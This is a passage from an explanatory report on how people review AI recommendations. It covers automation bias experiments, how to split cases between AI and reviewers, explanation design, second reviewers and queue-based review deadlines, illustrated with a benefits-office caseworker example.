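A benefits office might still have good reason to avoid the extra step. If the caseworker wrongly approves stopping a claimant's benefits, the claimant may be unable to pay her rent. If the caseworker wrongly rejects a stop, the office overpays but can try to recover the money. An office that considers the first mistake worse should care how many wrong stops are approved, even if the total number of mistakes stays the same.

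An accuracy of 66% or 68% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a worker who rejected every figure without looking at the tables would have scored 57%. The researchers calculated accuracy from the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

The workers caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of the figures with a spelling mistake, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of the figures that were wrong under the definitions in the instructions, even though a summary of the rules appeared on every screen. The back-pay mistake resembles this last type, because the caseworker has to know how the office treats back pay to see why the proposal is wrong.

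Beck and colleagues also varied whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and offered some workers a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%. Neither change made a meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, so a larger reward might work better, but the researchers also suggest that many workers were already doing their best on a difficult task.

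### Good advice that people reject

Reviewers don't always defer to algorithms. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. Participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, which people with automation bias would often fail to do. However, they followed the advice selectively, when it matched ethnic stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence" and consider it distinct from automation bias.

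Suppose the caseworker behaves this way. When the system flags a claimant she finds trustworthy for hidden income, she looks for an innocent explanation and finds the back pay. When it flags someone from a group she associates with benefit fraud, she finds the hidden income plausible and approves the stop. She could catch a high proportion of the system's mistakes overall, but the ones she misses would fall mostly on one group of claimants. Telling her to trust the system less might not help much, because she already distrusts it when its advice surprises her.

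The Greek teachers also removed nearly half of the AI's harsh error. Keeping the suggested grade would have left a gap of 3 points, but their average gap was 1.58. The evidence therefore supports partial deference better than complete acceptance of the AI's recommendations.

People also sometimes underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial published in 2024 in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with a language model and some with conventional resources only. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

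The physicians must have missed much of the help the model could have given, but they didn't necessarily read correct advice and reject it. They had to write their own questions for the model, and some may have asked the wrong ones. In the Pakistani trial, by contrast, the researchers supplied the recommendations.

Beck and colleagues offer a clearer example of people rejecting correct advice. The AI gave the right figure for one of their tables, which came from BlackBerry, but only 21% of workers accepted it. To see that the figure was right, workers needed to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Reviewers who don't understand a case can evidently reject correct recommendations as well as accept wrong ones.

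*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* adds some evidence from working clinics. It reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that helped with consultations between patients and specialists. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers also found no significant differences between the two sets of notes on diagnosis, test ordering, treatment plans or two other areas.

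The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot, PreA, wrote. It is weaker evidence about whether they would catch its mistakes. The test covered the notes as a whole, and the notes could look alike because PreA usually suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. Measuring how often doctors catch mistakes would require looking separately at the consultations in which PreA was wrong.

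### Trust, effort, responsibility and information

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people follow bad advice, and an office would respond to each one differently. If caseworkers approve wrongful stops because they trust the system too much, showing them its past mistakes might help. That would do little for caseworkers who already suspect a mistake but find it too much work to correct.

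The evidence on trust is mixed. Beck and colleagues surveyed people about their attitudes to AI, and a week later 1,230 of them checked the emissions tables. Those with favourable views of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate than the sceptics. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

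The design of the task also helped the sceptics. They rejected more correct figures than the others did, but this reduced their accuracy only a little because four of the seven figures were wrong. In an office whose system is right nineteen times out of twenty, the same suspicion could cause many more wrong rejections than it prevents wrong approvals. The sceptics might then be the less accurate group, although they would probably still catch more of the system's mistakes.

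The Greek teachers pose a different problem for this explanation. On average they rated the AI as less able, less fair and less responsible than a human colleague, yet they deferred more to its harsh grades. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. She suggests that people take a machine's strictness as a sign of competence.

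Goulas and colleagues try to support this with a statistical analysis that links about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh grades to the grader's perceived ability. This is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, which put the AI below a colleague in ability. If teachers defer more to graders they consider able, the AI label should have made them defer less. Teachers also gave the ratings after choosing their own grades, so they may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to justify those grades. The researchers call the analysis suggestive. Megalokonomou's explanation may be right, but the experiment provides weaker evidence for it than for the finding that teachers deferred to harsh AI grades.

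Effort has better experimental support, because Beck and colleagues assigned the extra step, typing one number, at random. They expected the result partly because earlier research had found that survey respondents learn to avoid answers that lead to more questions. A caseworker could similarly learn that rejecting a stop means more work. Reopening a benefits file takes more work than typing a number, so the effect might be larger in an office, though the experiment can't confirm this.

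Effort doesn't explain everything, however. The Greek teachers had to enter a grade whichever label they saw, and an 8 takes no longer to type than a 5. Reading the list of correct answers also took the same effort under both labels, so something about the AI label itself must have made the difference.

Responsibility may also become diffuse, meaning that each person feels less answerable for a decision because others share it. The caseworker may assume that the supplier has tested the system, while the supplier assumes that caseworkers will catch the system's mistakes. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the Pakistani trial, mentions diffuse responsibility as a possible cause of automation bias, along with overconfidence in technology and "cognitive offloading" (leaving mental work to a tool). But the trial compared good advice with bad, and all three causes would lower scores with bad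 advice, so that comparison can't distinguish between them.

Goulas and colleagues came closer to testing diffuse responsibility by asking teachers how responsible they considered the grader. They link these answers to about 47% of the AI label's effect on harsh grades. This figure has the same problems as the 73% for ability, and since the two add up to more than 100%, they must partly measure the same thing. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to tell some reviewers that they alone will answer for a mistake and others that they share the responsibility, then compare how often each group catches mistakes. None of these experiments did that, so diffuse responsibility still has the least support of the explanations.

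Finally, a reviewer may follow the system because she has little other basis for a decision. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check independently. The mammogram experiment fits this explanation, since experienced radiologists had more knowledge of their own to judge a wrong suggestion by. The emissions tables fit it too, since workers caught most of the errors they could see by comparing numbers but few of those that required them to understand the rules.

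Reviewers may have missed some of these errors because they lacked knowledge, rather than because they deferred to the AI. Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the figures without an AI's suggestion, and workers who don't understand the rules might have chosen the same wrong values unaided. Making reviewers more suspicious of the system won't fix errors caused by not understanding the rules.

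Giving reviewers more information doesn't always solve the problem either. Goulas and colleagues gave the teachers in their study almost everything they needed to work out the fair grade, and many still stayed close to the suggested one. The caseworker has the payslip in the file, but she has to open it, understand what "back pay" means under the office's rules, and be willing to contradict the system.

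### Short experiments and long jobs

The caseworker may review proposals from the same system for years. The teachers in Greece graded one exercise with a suggested grade, the physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six cases, and the online workers checked ten tables. Even the radiologists read only 50 images. These experiments can show how people respond to a system that is new to them, but not how they respond once it has become part of their job.

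Long experience with the system could help. After a few months the caseworker might notice that it often mistakes back pay for hidden income, and start opening the payslip whenever an employer reports an unusually high figure. But she can only learn this if she finds out when she was wrong, which may not happen if claimants don't complain or if another department handles their complaints. Experience could also make her less careful, because after two hundred correct proposals she may see little reason to open the next payslip. The results for the very experienced radiologists don't settle whether experience with a system helps, because they had years of practice at reading mammograms but none with the supposed AI product.

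The experiments also contained far more errors than a useful system should produce. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the radiologists' last 40 mammograms, half of the cases one group of physicians saw, and four of the seven tables that counted towards the online workers' results. Researchers need frequent errors to get a result from a short session. If a system is wrong once in a hundred cases, reviewers have much less reason to expect an error in any given case and may catch a smaller share of the errors.

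Real consequences might make professionals more careful than these participants. The online workers earned £1.95 for the task, and the teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity. A caseworker's decision affects someone's income, and she may have to defend it on appeal. But her employer may push her towards approval, as happened in the Robodebt scheme and the Polish employment services. An experiment can't measure that pressure if its participants have no manager or backlog.

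A short session also leaves little time for approval fatigue to develop. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too short to reveal it, and that typing in corrections might feel more burdensome as the work goes on. Their workers averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. They may simply have become quicker with practice, and ten tables are too few to show whether they would have checked the hundredth as carefully.

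## Choosing which cases a person reviews and what the person sees

An organisation can reduce wrong approvals by changing which cases it sends to reviewers and what appears on their screens. The two choices affect each other. A caseworker who receives a third as many files can spend three times as long on each, which allows a more careful review.

### Four ways to select cases

The simplest rule is to review every case. The ICO favours this rule in its draft guidance, since it does not accept spot checks. An office that reviews every case also doesn't have to guess in advance where its system goes wrong.

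The drawback is that reviewing every file takes time. If the benefits system proposes 300 stops a week and the office has 25 hours of caseworker time, each file gets five minutes, which is rarely enough to ring an employer. Reviewers may also pay less attention as the system improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on AI tools that fail rarely but unpredictably. As these tools become more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them.

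The office could instead have the caseworker review only cases above a threshold of harm or irreversibility, so that she spends her time where a mistake would do the most damage. Harm is hard to measure, though. The size of the payment is easy to look up, but one claimant may lose her flat over a missing €150 while another covers a missing €1,000 from savings. A better test is whether a mistake could cause harm that the office couldn't put right by paying arrears two weeks later, such as an eviction, but its database probably has no field for that. A threshold also misses small mistakes that affect many people. If a programming error takes €40 from each of ten thousand claimants, a caseworker may never see any of those cases.

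Another option is to review the cases in which the system is uncertain. This works well if the system's confidence is low when it is wrong, but it misses errors made with high confidence. In the back-pay case, nothing lowers the system's confidence because it has no field for back pay. Suppose it gives each stop in a group a 95% chance of being correct, and 95% of them are. If four in every hundred of those stops involve back pay, the system could get all four wrong and the group's accuracy would still match the 95% estimate.

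Random samples can reveal mistakes that nobody expected, including those in files where the system proposed nothing. But they protect only the claimants whose files the office draws. A 5% sample leaves about 95% of the wrong stops in place. A small sample may also miss the problem entirely. If one stop in a hundred is wrong, a sample of 100 stops has a 37% chance of containing no wrong ones, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance.

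### Dividing the work between people and AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised 2026) tested the third rule, selection by uncertainty. They studied which cases an AI should decide alone and which it should pass to a person.

In the experiment, an AI rates how likely a statement is to be true. The researchers adjust the ratings so that they are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of statements rated at 80% are true. Their central measure, V(x), is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing its adjusted rating, x.

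An AI deciding alone would call a statement true if x is above 50% and false if it is below, so its accuracy is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At a rating of 80% it is right 80% of the time, and at 24% it is right 76% of the time. To get the most correct answers, an organisation should give people only the cases in which V(x) is higher than the AI's accuracy.

V is what economists call a sufficient statistic. A designer who knows V can choose the best arrangement without knowing why people succeed or fail, because V already reflects their knowledge, biases and effort. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer words it or chooses the cases.

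To estimate V, the researchers recruited 1,501 American adults online in July 2024. Each participant judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, each shown with a rating from GPT-4o. Participants could search the web, but GPT-4o had no internet access. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and saw the right answer after each statement. The researchers then calculated how accurate participants were at each GPT-4o rating.

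People did better than the AI when its rating was between 33% and 69%. At 50%, for example, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right half the time. Outside that range, the AI alone did better than people. At 24%, people were right about 73% of the time and the AI 76%.

In September 2024 the researchers tested five arrangements on new participants, who made 80,000 judgments in total. The table also shows the AI's accuracy on its own. Cases that the AI decided count as taking zero time.

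| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the rating | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the rating | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, with one of three broad ratings | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest without the rating | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
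| AI decides confident cases, people the rest with the rating | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Having people review every statement took the most time and was slightly less accurate than using the AI alone. The best arrangement was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone and took less than half the human time of full review.

Unlike people with automation bias, these participants gave the AI's rating too little weight and their own information too much, mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. They spent about 40% less time checking a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its rating was 50%, but they still overruled some confident ratings.

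The August 2026 revision estimates results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access. Sol alone classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. If people reviewed every statement and saw Sol's ratings, predicted accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best arrangement would send people 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points above Sol alone. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's ratings as they did to GPT-4o's. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes by hand and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

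### Why a benefits office might choose differently

Every mistake counted equally in the experiment, but the benefits office may consider a wrongful stop much worse than a wrongful payment. Suppose it judges a wrongful stop ten times as harmful, and its caseworkers approve 20% of the wrongful stops they see and reject 10% of the correct ones. The next table compares three ways of handling 100 proposed stops, with harm measured in wrongful payments.

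| System's rating of the stops | Who decides | Wrongful stops | Wrongful payments | Total mistakes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% likely correct | System stops all | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 90% likely correct | Caseworker | 2 | 9 | 11 | 29 |
| 90% likely correct | Office pays everyone | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 60% likely correct | System stops all | 40 | 0 | 40 | 400 |
| 60% likely correct | Caseworker | 8 | 6 | 14 | 86 |
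| 60% likely correct | Office pays everyone | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

An office that only wanted to minimise mistakes would automate the stops rated 90% and send the others to caseworkers, much as in the experiment. An office that wanted to minimise harm would instead have caseworkers review the stops rated 90%, and would keep paying the claimants whose stops the system rated 60%, without review.

The result for the uncertain stops depends on the weights. If a wrongful stop is only five times as harmful, review is best for both groups. Under either weight, caseworkers cause the least harm on the confident stops, even though they make slightly more mistakes there than the system would. Agarwal and colleagues' method allows for goals other than accuracy, so an office could use it to minimize harm.

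An office shouldn't borrow the 33% and 69% limits either. The participants were members of the public checking facts, while a caseworker has a payslip the system never used. To estimate V for her, the office would group past cases by the system's rating and find out how often she decided correctly in each group. It can't rely on appeals, because many claimants with a good case never appeal. It would need to thoroughly re-examine a random sample of her decisions, including stops the system was confident about.

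### When to hide the system's rating

People in the experiment did better on average when they saw the AI's rating, because of the shape of V. If equal numbers of statements are rated 40% and 60%, people who see the ratings achieve the average of V(40%) and V(60%). If they are told only that half the statements are true, they achieve V(50%). Hiding the ratings therefore helps only if V(50%) is higher than that average. In the experiment V was roughly convex (it curved upwards at both ends), so hiding the ratings brought no benefit.

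V can have a different shape if confident ratings greatly reduce people's effort. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which people were more accurate with a less precise AI because they put in less effort with the more precise one. An earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal and others also found that withholding the AI's assessment improved accuracy in some cases.

Even in the fact-checking experiment, hiding the rating had almost no effect on accuracy once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about. Accuracy was 74.7% without the rating and 74.9% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. An uncertain rating gives a reviewer little information, so an office that sends people only uncertain cases might reasonably hide it. But when people reviewed every case, hiding the rating reduced accuracy by 3.5 points, so an office that reviews everything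 would do better to delay the rating than to remove it.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

If the caseworker sees "stop payment: €1,000 undeclared" before she opens the file, she may look only for evidence that fits. Asking her to record her own view first gives the office a judgment the system hasn't influenced. In the fact-checking experiment, the answers of people who judged without the rating correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). The people and the AI were therefore often wrong about different statements, which makes a second opinion useful.

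Judging first is an example of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and others explain the idea with dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions quickly, using shortcuts. An explanation doesn't help someone who takes a shortcut and doesn't read it closely. In earlier studies, when AI advice was wrong, people who received it with an explanation still made worse decisions on average than they would have made without AI. A forcing step interrupts the shortcut, which Buçinca and others conclude can reduce overreliance.

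Judging first also has risks. The fact-checkers' main weakness was overconfidence in their own information, and a caseworker who has written down an answer may defend it even when the system is right to disagree. In the benefits office, this is less worrying if her first answer is to keep paying, because wrongly continuing a payment does less harm than wrongly stopping it.

The extra time depends on what the reviewer has to do. People who judged without the AI's rating took about four seconds, or 8%, longer per statement. A caseworker who has to record a view would need more time. An extra minute per file would add five hours a week for 300 files, a fifth of the office's 25 hours.

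The office should therefore use the minute to ask her a question she can answer only by reading the payslip, such as which month each amount relates to. She will then probably see that €1,000 relates to last year. If the office instead asks her to tick "I have considered all the evidence", she can do so without opening the payslip.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

Many systems give a written reason for each recommendation so that the reviewer can judge whether the recommendation is sound. A field experiment led by Harvard Business School suggests that these reasons can make people follow the system more without improving their decisions.

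For *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social ventures. They recruited 72 experts and 156 community screeners to decide which of 48 entries in a health competition should advance to the next round. They randomly assigned screeners to work without AI, to see GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, or to see the recommendation with a written rationale.

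Screeners who saw an AI recommendation, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. On subjective criteria, they followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which screeners could check against facts. Experts in the field responded in much the same way as the other screeners.

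Like any language model, GPT-4 wrote its rationales the same way it wrote its recommendations, by producing plausible text. The rationales were not records of how it had reached the recommendations, so a fluent rationale is weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejection overrode them more often, especially when they had the written rationale. Engaging with a reason may have exposed its flaws, or screeners who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more to find grounds to reject it.

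A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but the rationales brought no further improvement. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version finds that only the bare recommendations improved decisions, and that the rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

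The versions therefore differ on whether explained recommendations are better than no AI, but they all report that adding explanations did not improve decisions. The panel's view is also a less reliable standard of correctness than a payslip, because experts can disagree about which ventures deserve funding.

Research in other settings has had broadly similar results. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender rather than factors relevant to the task, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. DHInsights (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which doctors and laypeople judged images of skin lesions, and explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

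An office need not remove all explanations. People may ignore an explanation because checking it is as much work as doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Participants could check the summary by reading the passage or by studying the explanation, which was equally hard. They tended to accept the AI's answer instead. The researcher Vasconcelos argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

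This may help explain the Harvard result. A screener can check a factual claim against the entry, but she has no quick way to check a well-written opinion that a venture lacks originality, so the rationale gives her an argument without making the judgment easier.

In the benefits office, a useful screen would show the caseworker the declared earnings, the employer's figure and the lines of the payslip side by side, with the office's rule on back pay underneath. She could then check the proposal in less time than it would take to search the file. A paragraph on why the claimant appears to have hidden income would be the wrong kind of explanation, because every figure in it could be correct and she would still have to find the back pay herself. Reading 300 of these paragraphs a week, at 20 seconds each, would also take 100 minutes.

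### A second independent reviewer

The office could also require two caseworkers to approve a stop separately, as the AI Act will require for matches in remote biometric identification. The second caseworker helps if she notices what the first one missed.

Suppose 30 of the week's 300 proposed stops are wrong, and caseworkers again approve 20% of the wrong stops and reject 10% of the correct ones. With one reviewer, six wrong stops go ahead and the office rejects 27 correct ones. If two reviewers must both approve a stop, and their mistakes are unrelated, about one wrong stop goes ahead. But the office rejects about 51 correct stops, because either reviewer can block one.

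The second caseworker doesn't need to read the files that the first one rejected. Reading the other 249 at five minutes each would still take her nearly 21 hours, almost doubling the total review time.

However, the two caseworkers' mistakes are probably related. If the six wrong stops all involve back pay and neither caseworker knows the rule, the second will approve all six too. She may also approve a stop because she sees that a colleague approved it. The office should hide the first answer from her, and it could choose a second reviewer with different knowledge, such as a colleague who used to run a payroll.

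### A review step for the benefits office

The benefits office should probably have a caseworker approve every proposed stop before it takes effect, because the system can be most confident when it makes the kind of mistake that the payslip would reveal. If 300 files a week are too many, the office can have the system drop its weakest proposals and keep paying those claimants. This saves caseworkers' time at the risk of some overpayments, and nobody loses a payment without review.

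When the caseworker opens a file, the screen should first show the earnings figures and the payslip, with a field for the month each amount relates to. It should show the proposed stop only after she has filled these in. If she dates the €1,000 to last year, the screen can show the rule on back pay next to her answer. If she then rejects the stop, the claimant is paid on Friday.

A second reviewer makes most sense for stops that would leave a claimant with no payment. If the first caseworker approves 30 of these a week, the second review takes two and a half hours. The office should also review a few randomly chosen files in which the system proposed nothing, to catch omissions such as the underpaid housing supplement. Twenty files at fifteen minutes each would take another five hours.

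## How long the reviewer should have

If a caseworker has to approve every stop before it takes effect, the benefits office has to decide how long the system waits for her answer. If the wait is too short, requests expire before anyone reads them, and if it is too long, her answer comes too late to matter.

### The floor and the ceiling

The shortest workable window has to cover the time a reviewer takes to notice the request, the time the request waits in the queue, and the time she needs to read the case and decide. Deciding can take much longer than reading. Suppose a caseworker usually notices a request within two working hours, the request waits up to six more, and she reads the file in ten minutes. If she then has to ring the employer and wait eight working hours for an answer, the shortest workable window is just over 16 working hours.

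The office should base these figures on slow but ordinary cases, because a deadline set from averages will be too short for many requests. Past records can help, but only if the old deadline didn't affect them. For example, if every request expired after 48 hours, the records can't include answers that took longer.

The review window should end, at the latest, when delay starts to do harm or the proposal goes out of date, whichever comes first. For the benefits office, delay starts to do harm at Friday's payment run, but the proposal could go out of date sooner. If the employer corrects its report on Wednesday and marks the extra €1,000 as back pay, Monday's proposal rests on a figure that the employer has withdrawn. A caseworker who approves it on Thursday using Monday's information makes an easily avoidable mistake. The system should compare the earnings again when she approves, and withdraw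 the request if they have changed. The law can also set an earlier limit, particularly once the affected person has asked for a review.

Sometimes a reviewer needs more time than the decision can wait, and then no deadline works. The office can send its requests earlier in the week, send caseworkers fewer of them or hire more staff. It can also tell caseworkers to read faster, which is tempting because it costs nothing at first.

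### Counting staffed hours

Suppose the office is open from 8:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, and the system raises a request at 17:00 on a Friday with a four-hour window. If the window counts every hour, it closes at 21:00 that evening, before anyone could have seen the request. In the office's records, the request will look the same as one that a caseworker ignored for four working hours. If the window counts only staffed hours, it closes at noon on Monday, or at noon on Tuesday if Monday is a public holiday.

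Longer windows have the same problem. A 48-hour window that opens at nine on Monday includes 18 staffed hours, which is enough for the caseworker to ring the employer. One that opens at nine on Friday includes eight. An hour should also count as staffed only if somebody who can decide the case is working on the queue. If the caseworkers answer phones every morning, only half of the office's opening hours are available for review.

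The ceiling is still measured in clock hours, because a claimant's rent falls due whether or not the office is open. If payments ran at 6:00 on Monday, the Friday evening request would have 61 hours before the payment run, none of them staffed. The system can count the staffed hours before the ceiling when it raises the request. If there are fewer than the floor requires, it should send the request to someone on call or postpone the stop until the next payment.

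The office should also check how many requests arrive together. Suppose the system compares earnings over the weekend and raises all 300 of the week's proposals at nine on Monday. If the caseworkers have five hours a day in total for reviews and each file takes five minutes, they can read about 120 files on Monday and Tuesday. With a 48-hour window, most of the other 180 requests would expire unread, even though the office has enough review time for all 300 over the week.

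### Waiting in the queue

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, gives the basic limit on review. The number of outputs that need review, multiplied by the time each one needs, must be no more than the reviewers' available time. The benefits office only just meets this condition, since 300 files at five minutes each take exactly its 25 hours.

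That would be enough if cases arrived at a steady pace and each took five minutes. But when cases arrive at random, reviewers are sometimes idle, and they can't use that lost time later when several cases arrive at once. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models human review of AI output as a queue with random arrivals. The queue keeps growing unless average demand is strictly below the reviewers' capacity, and waits can become long well before demand reaches capacity.

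The Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges, shows how long. Take a bank whose system holds suspicious transfers and proposes to block them. It holds 40 transfers an hour, a reviewer needs six minutes for each on average, and five reviewers are on duty. The bank wants a reviewer to open each case within 15 minutes. The formula uses these symbols:

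- λ is the average number of cases that arrive per hour, here 40
- μ is the average number of cases one reviewer can finish per hour, here 10
- c is the number of reviewers, here 5
- a is λ/μ, the average number of reviewers the work would keep busy, here 4
- t is the waiting time in hours that the bank wants to stay under, here 0.25
- W is the time a case waits before a reviewer opens it

The calculation starts with two intermediate quantities, S and T:

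S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

T = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. S covers the situations in which at least one reviewer is free, and T covers those in which all of them are busy. The probability that a new case has to wait at all is therefore:

P(W > 0) = T/(S + T)

The probability that it waits longer than t is:

P(W > t) = P(W > 0) × e^(−(cμ − λ)t)

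Here e is about 2.718, and cμ − λ is the team's spare capacity in cases per hour. For the bank, S is 34.3 and T is 42.7, so 55% of cases wait. The team can finish 50 cases an hour and receives 40, so the last factor is e^(−2.5), or about 0.082. About 4.5% of cases (0.55 × 0.082) therefore wait more than 15 minutes.

| Cases per hour | Minutes per case | Reviewers | Time reviewers are busy | Average wait | Cases waiting over 15 minutes |
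|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 5 | 80% | 3.3 minutes | 4.5% |
| 48 | 6 | 5 | 96% | 27 minutes | 55% |
| 48 | 6 | 6 | 80% | 2.6 minutes | 2.6% |
| 48 | 5 | 5 | 80% | 2.8 minutes | 2.8% |

When the number of cases rises by 20%, the share that wait too long becomes twelve times as large, because the team's spare capacity falls from ten cases an hour to two. If ten extra transfers arrive at once, the team needs about an hour to clear them at the lower volume and about five hours at the higher one. At the higher volume, another bunch of cases will usually arrive before the team has cleared the first.

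The formula assumes that cases arrive independently and at a constant average rate. In a wave of fraud, many suspicious transfers arrive together, so waits will be longer than the table shows.

It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If the average is six minutes, 37% of reviews would take longer than that and 8% would take longer than 15 minutes. Real review times may vary more than this. Suppose nine cases in ten take three minutes, and the tenth takes 33 because the reviewer has to ring the customer. The average review still takes six minutes, but the average wait is about 63% longer than with exponential times, according to Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, which treats the whole team as a single reviewer. A bank could therefore shorten the wait for everyone by moving the long cases to a separate queue.

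Finally, the formula assumes that late cases stay in the queue until somebody reads them. If cases instead expire after waiting 15 minutes, reviewers spend no time on them and the cases behind them move up. With the other assumptions unchanged, about 4.6% of cases would expire when 48 arrive an hour, compared with the 55% that would wait too long if they all stayed. At 40 an hour, 0.9% would expire. However, nobody would read the expired cases, about two an hour at the higher rate, and the bank would decide them by applying its default for unanswered requests.

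### How deadlines shorten the reading

The last two rows of the table are almost the same. The bank can bring its waits back under control by hiring a sixth reviewer or by having its five reviewers spend five minutes on each case. A manager who looks only at missed deadlines will see no difference between these options, except that hiring adds a salary. Reviewers may also speed up without being told to if they can see the queue growing.

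Bartolucci and Vivo derive this behaviour mathematically. When the queue is long, a minute spent on one case delays all the cases behind it. A reviewer who wants to minimise total losses will therefore pass more low- and medium-risk cases without checking them, and will spend less time on the risky ones she does check. This result is theoretical, and Bartolucci and Vivo did not observe real reviewers.

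Their model also includes the work that returns to reviewers when they miss a mistake. Suppose the bank's reviewers take 40 minutes to resolve a customer's complaint. Cutting a minute from each review saves 40 minutes over 40 cases, but if the faster reading causes one more complaint among those cases, the saving is gone. The queue will probably be longer too, because the complaint occupies a reviewer for 40 minutes at once. The bank would then see a saving only if it left complaints out of the calculation or another department handled them.

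Patent offices provide evidence from real work, though without AI. American patent examiners get less time per application when they are promoted. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through successive promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Because the study compares each examiner with her earlier self, the result can't be explained by lenient examiners being promoted more often, but promotions may change other things about an examiner's work besides the time allowed.

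Too little time can push a reviewer toward the decision that takes less work. Frakes and Wasserman explain that the law presumes a patent application meets the requirements when it is filed, so an examiner who runs out of time to find a reason for refusal may grant the patent. The same could happen to the benefits caseworker if she can approve a stop with one click but has to find the back pay to reject it. Patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, so even a reviewer with many hours per case can run out of time.

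### Advice before and after the person's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people under time pressure follow an AI's bad advice more often. In each puzzle, participants played a doctor who had to work out the best medicine for a sick alien from its symptoms and a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, always with a short explanation.

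In the main experiment, 316 online participants solved puzzles for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without timers on the screen, and varied the AI's role. One group had no AI, a second saw its advice together with the puzzle, and a third saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a mixture. The timers showed the time left in the session and a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers turned red and went below zero, but nothing else happened.

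| When the advice appeared | Score without / with timers | Seconds per puzzle without / with timers | Flawed advice followed without / with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| Before the person's answer | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| After the person's answer | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

The score is 1 for the best medicine and 0.5 for the second-best. Flawed advice means either a wrong or a second-best recommendation.

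With timers, people who saw the advice first followed 59% of the flawed recommendations, compared with 41% without them. Yet their score fell by only 0.03, because following the AI more often also meant accepting more of its good advice. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly notice that its reviewers had become much worse at rejecting flawed advice, which is what it employs them to do.

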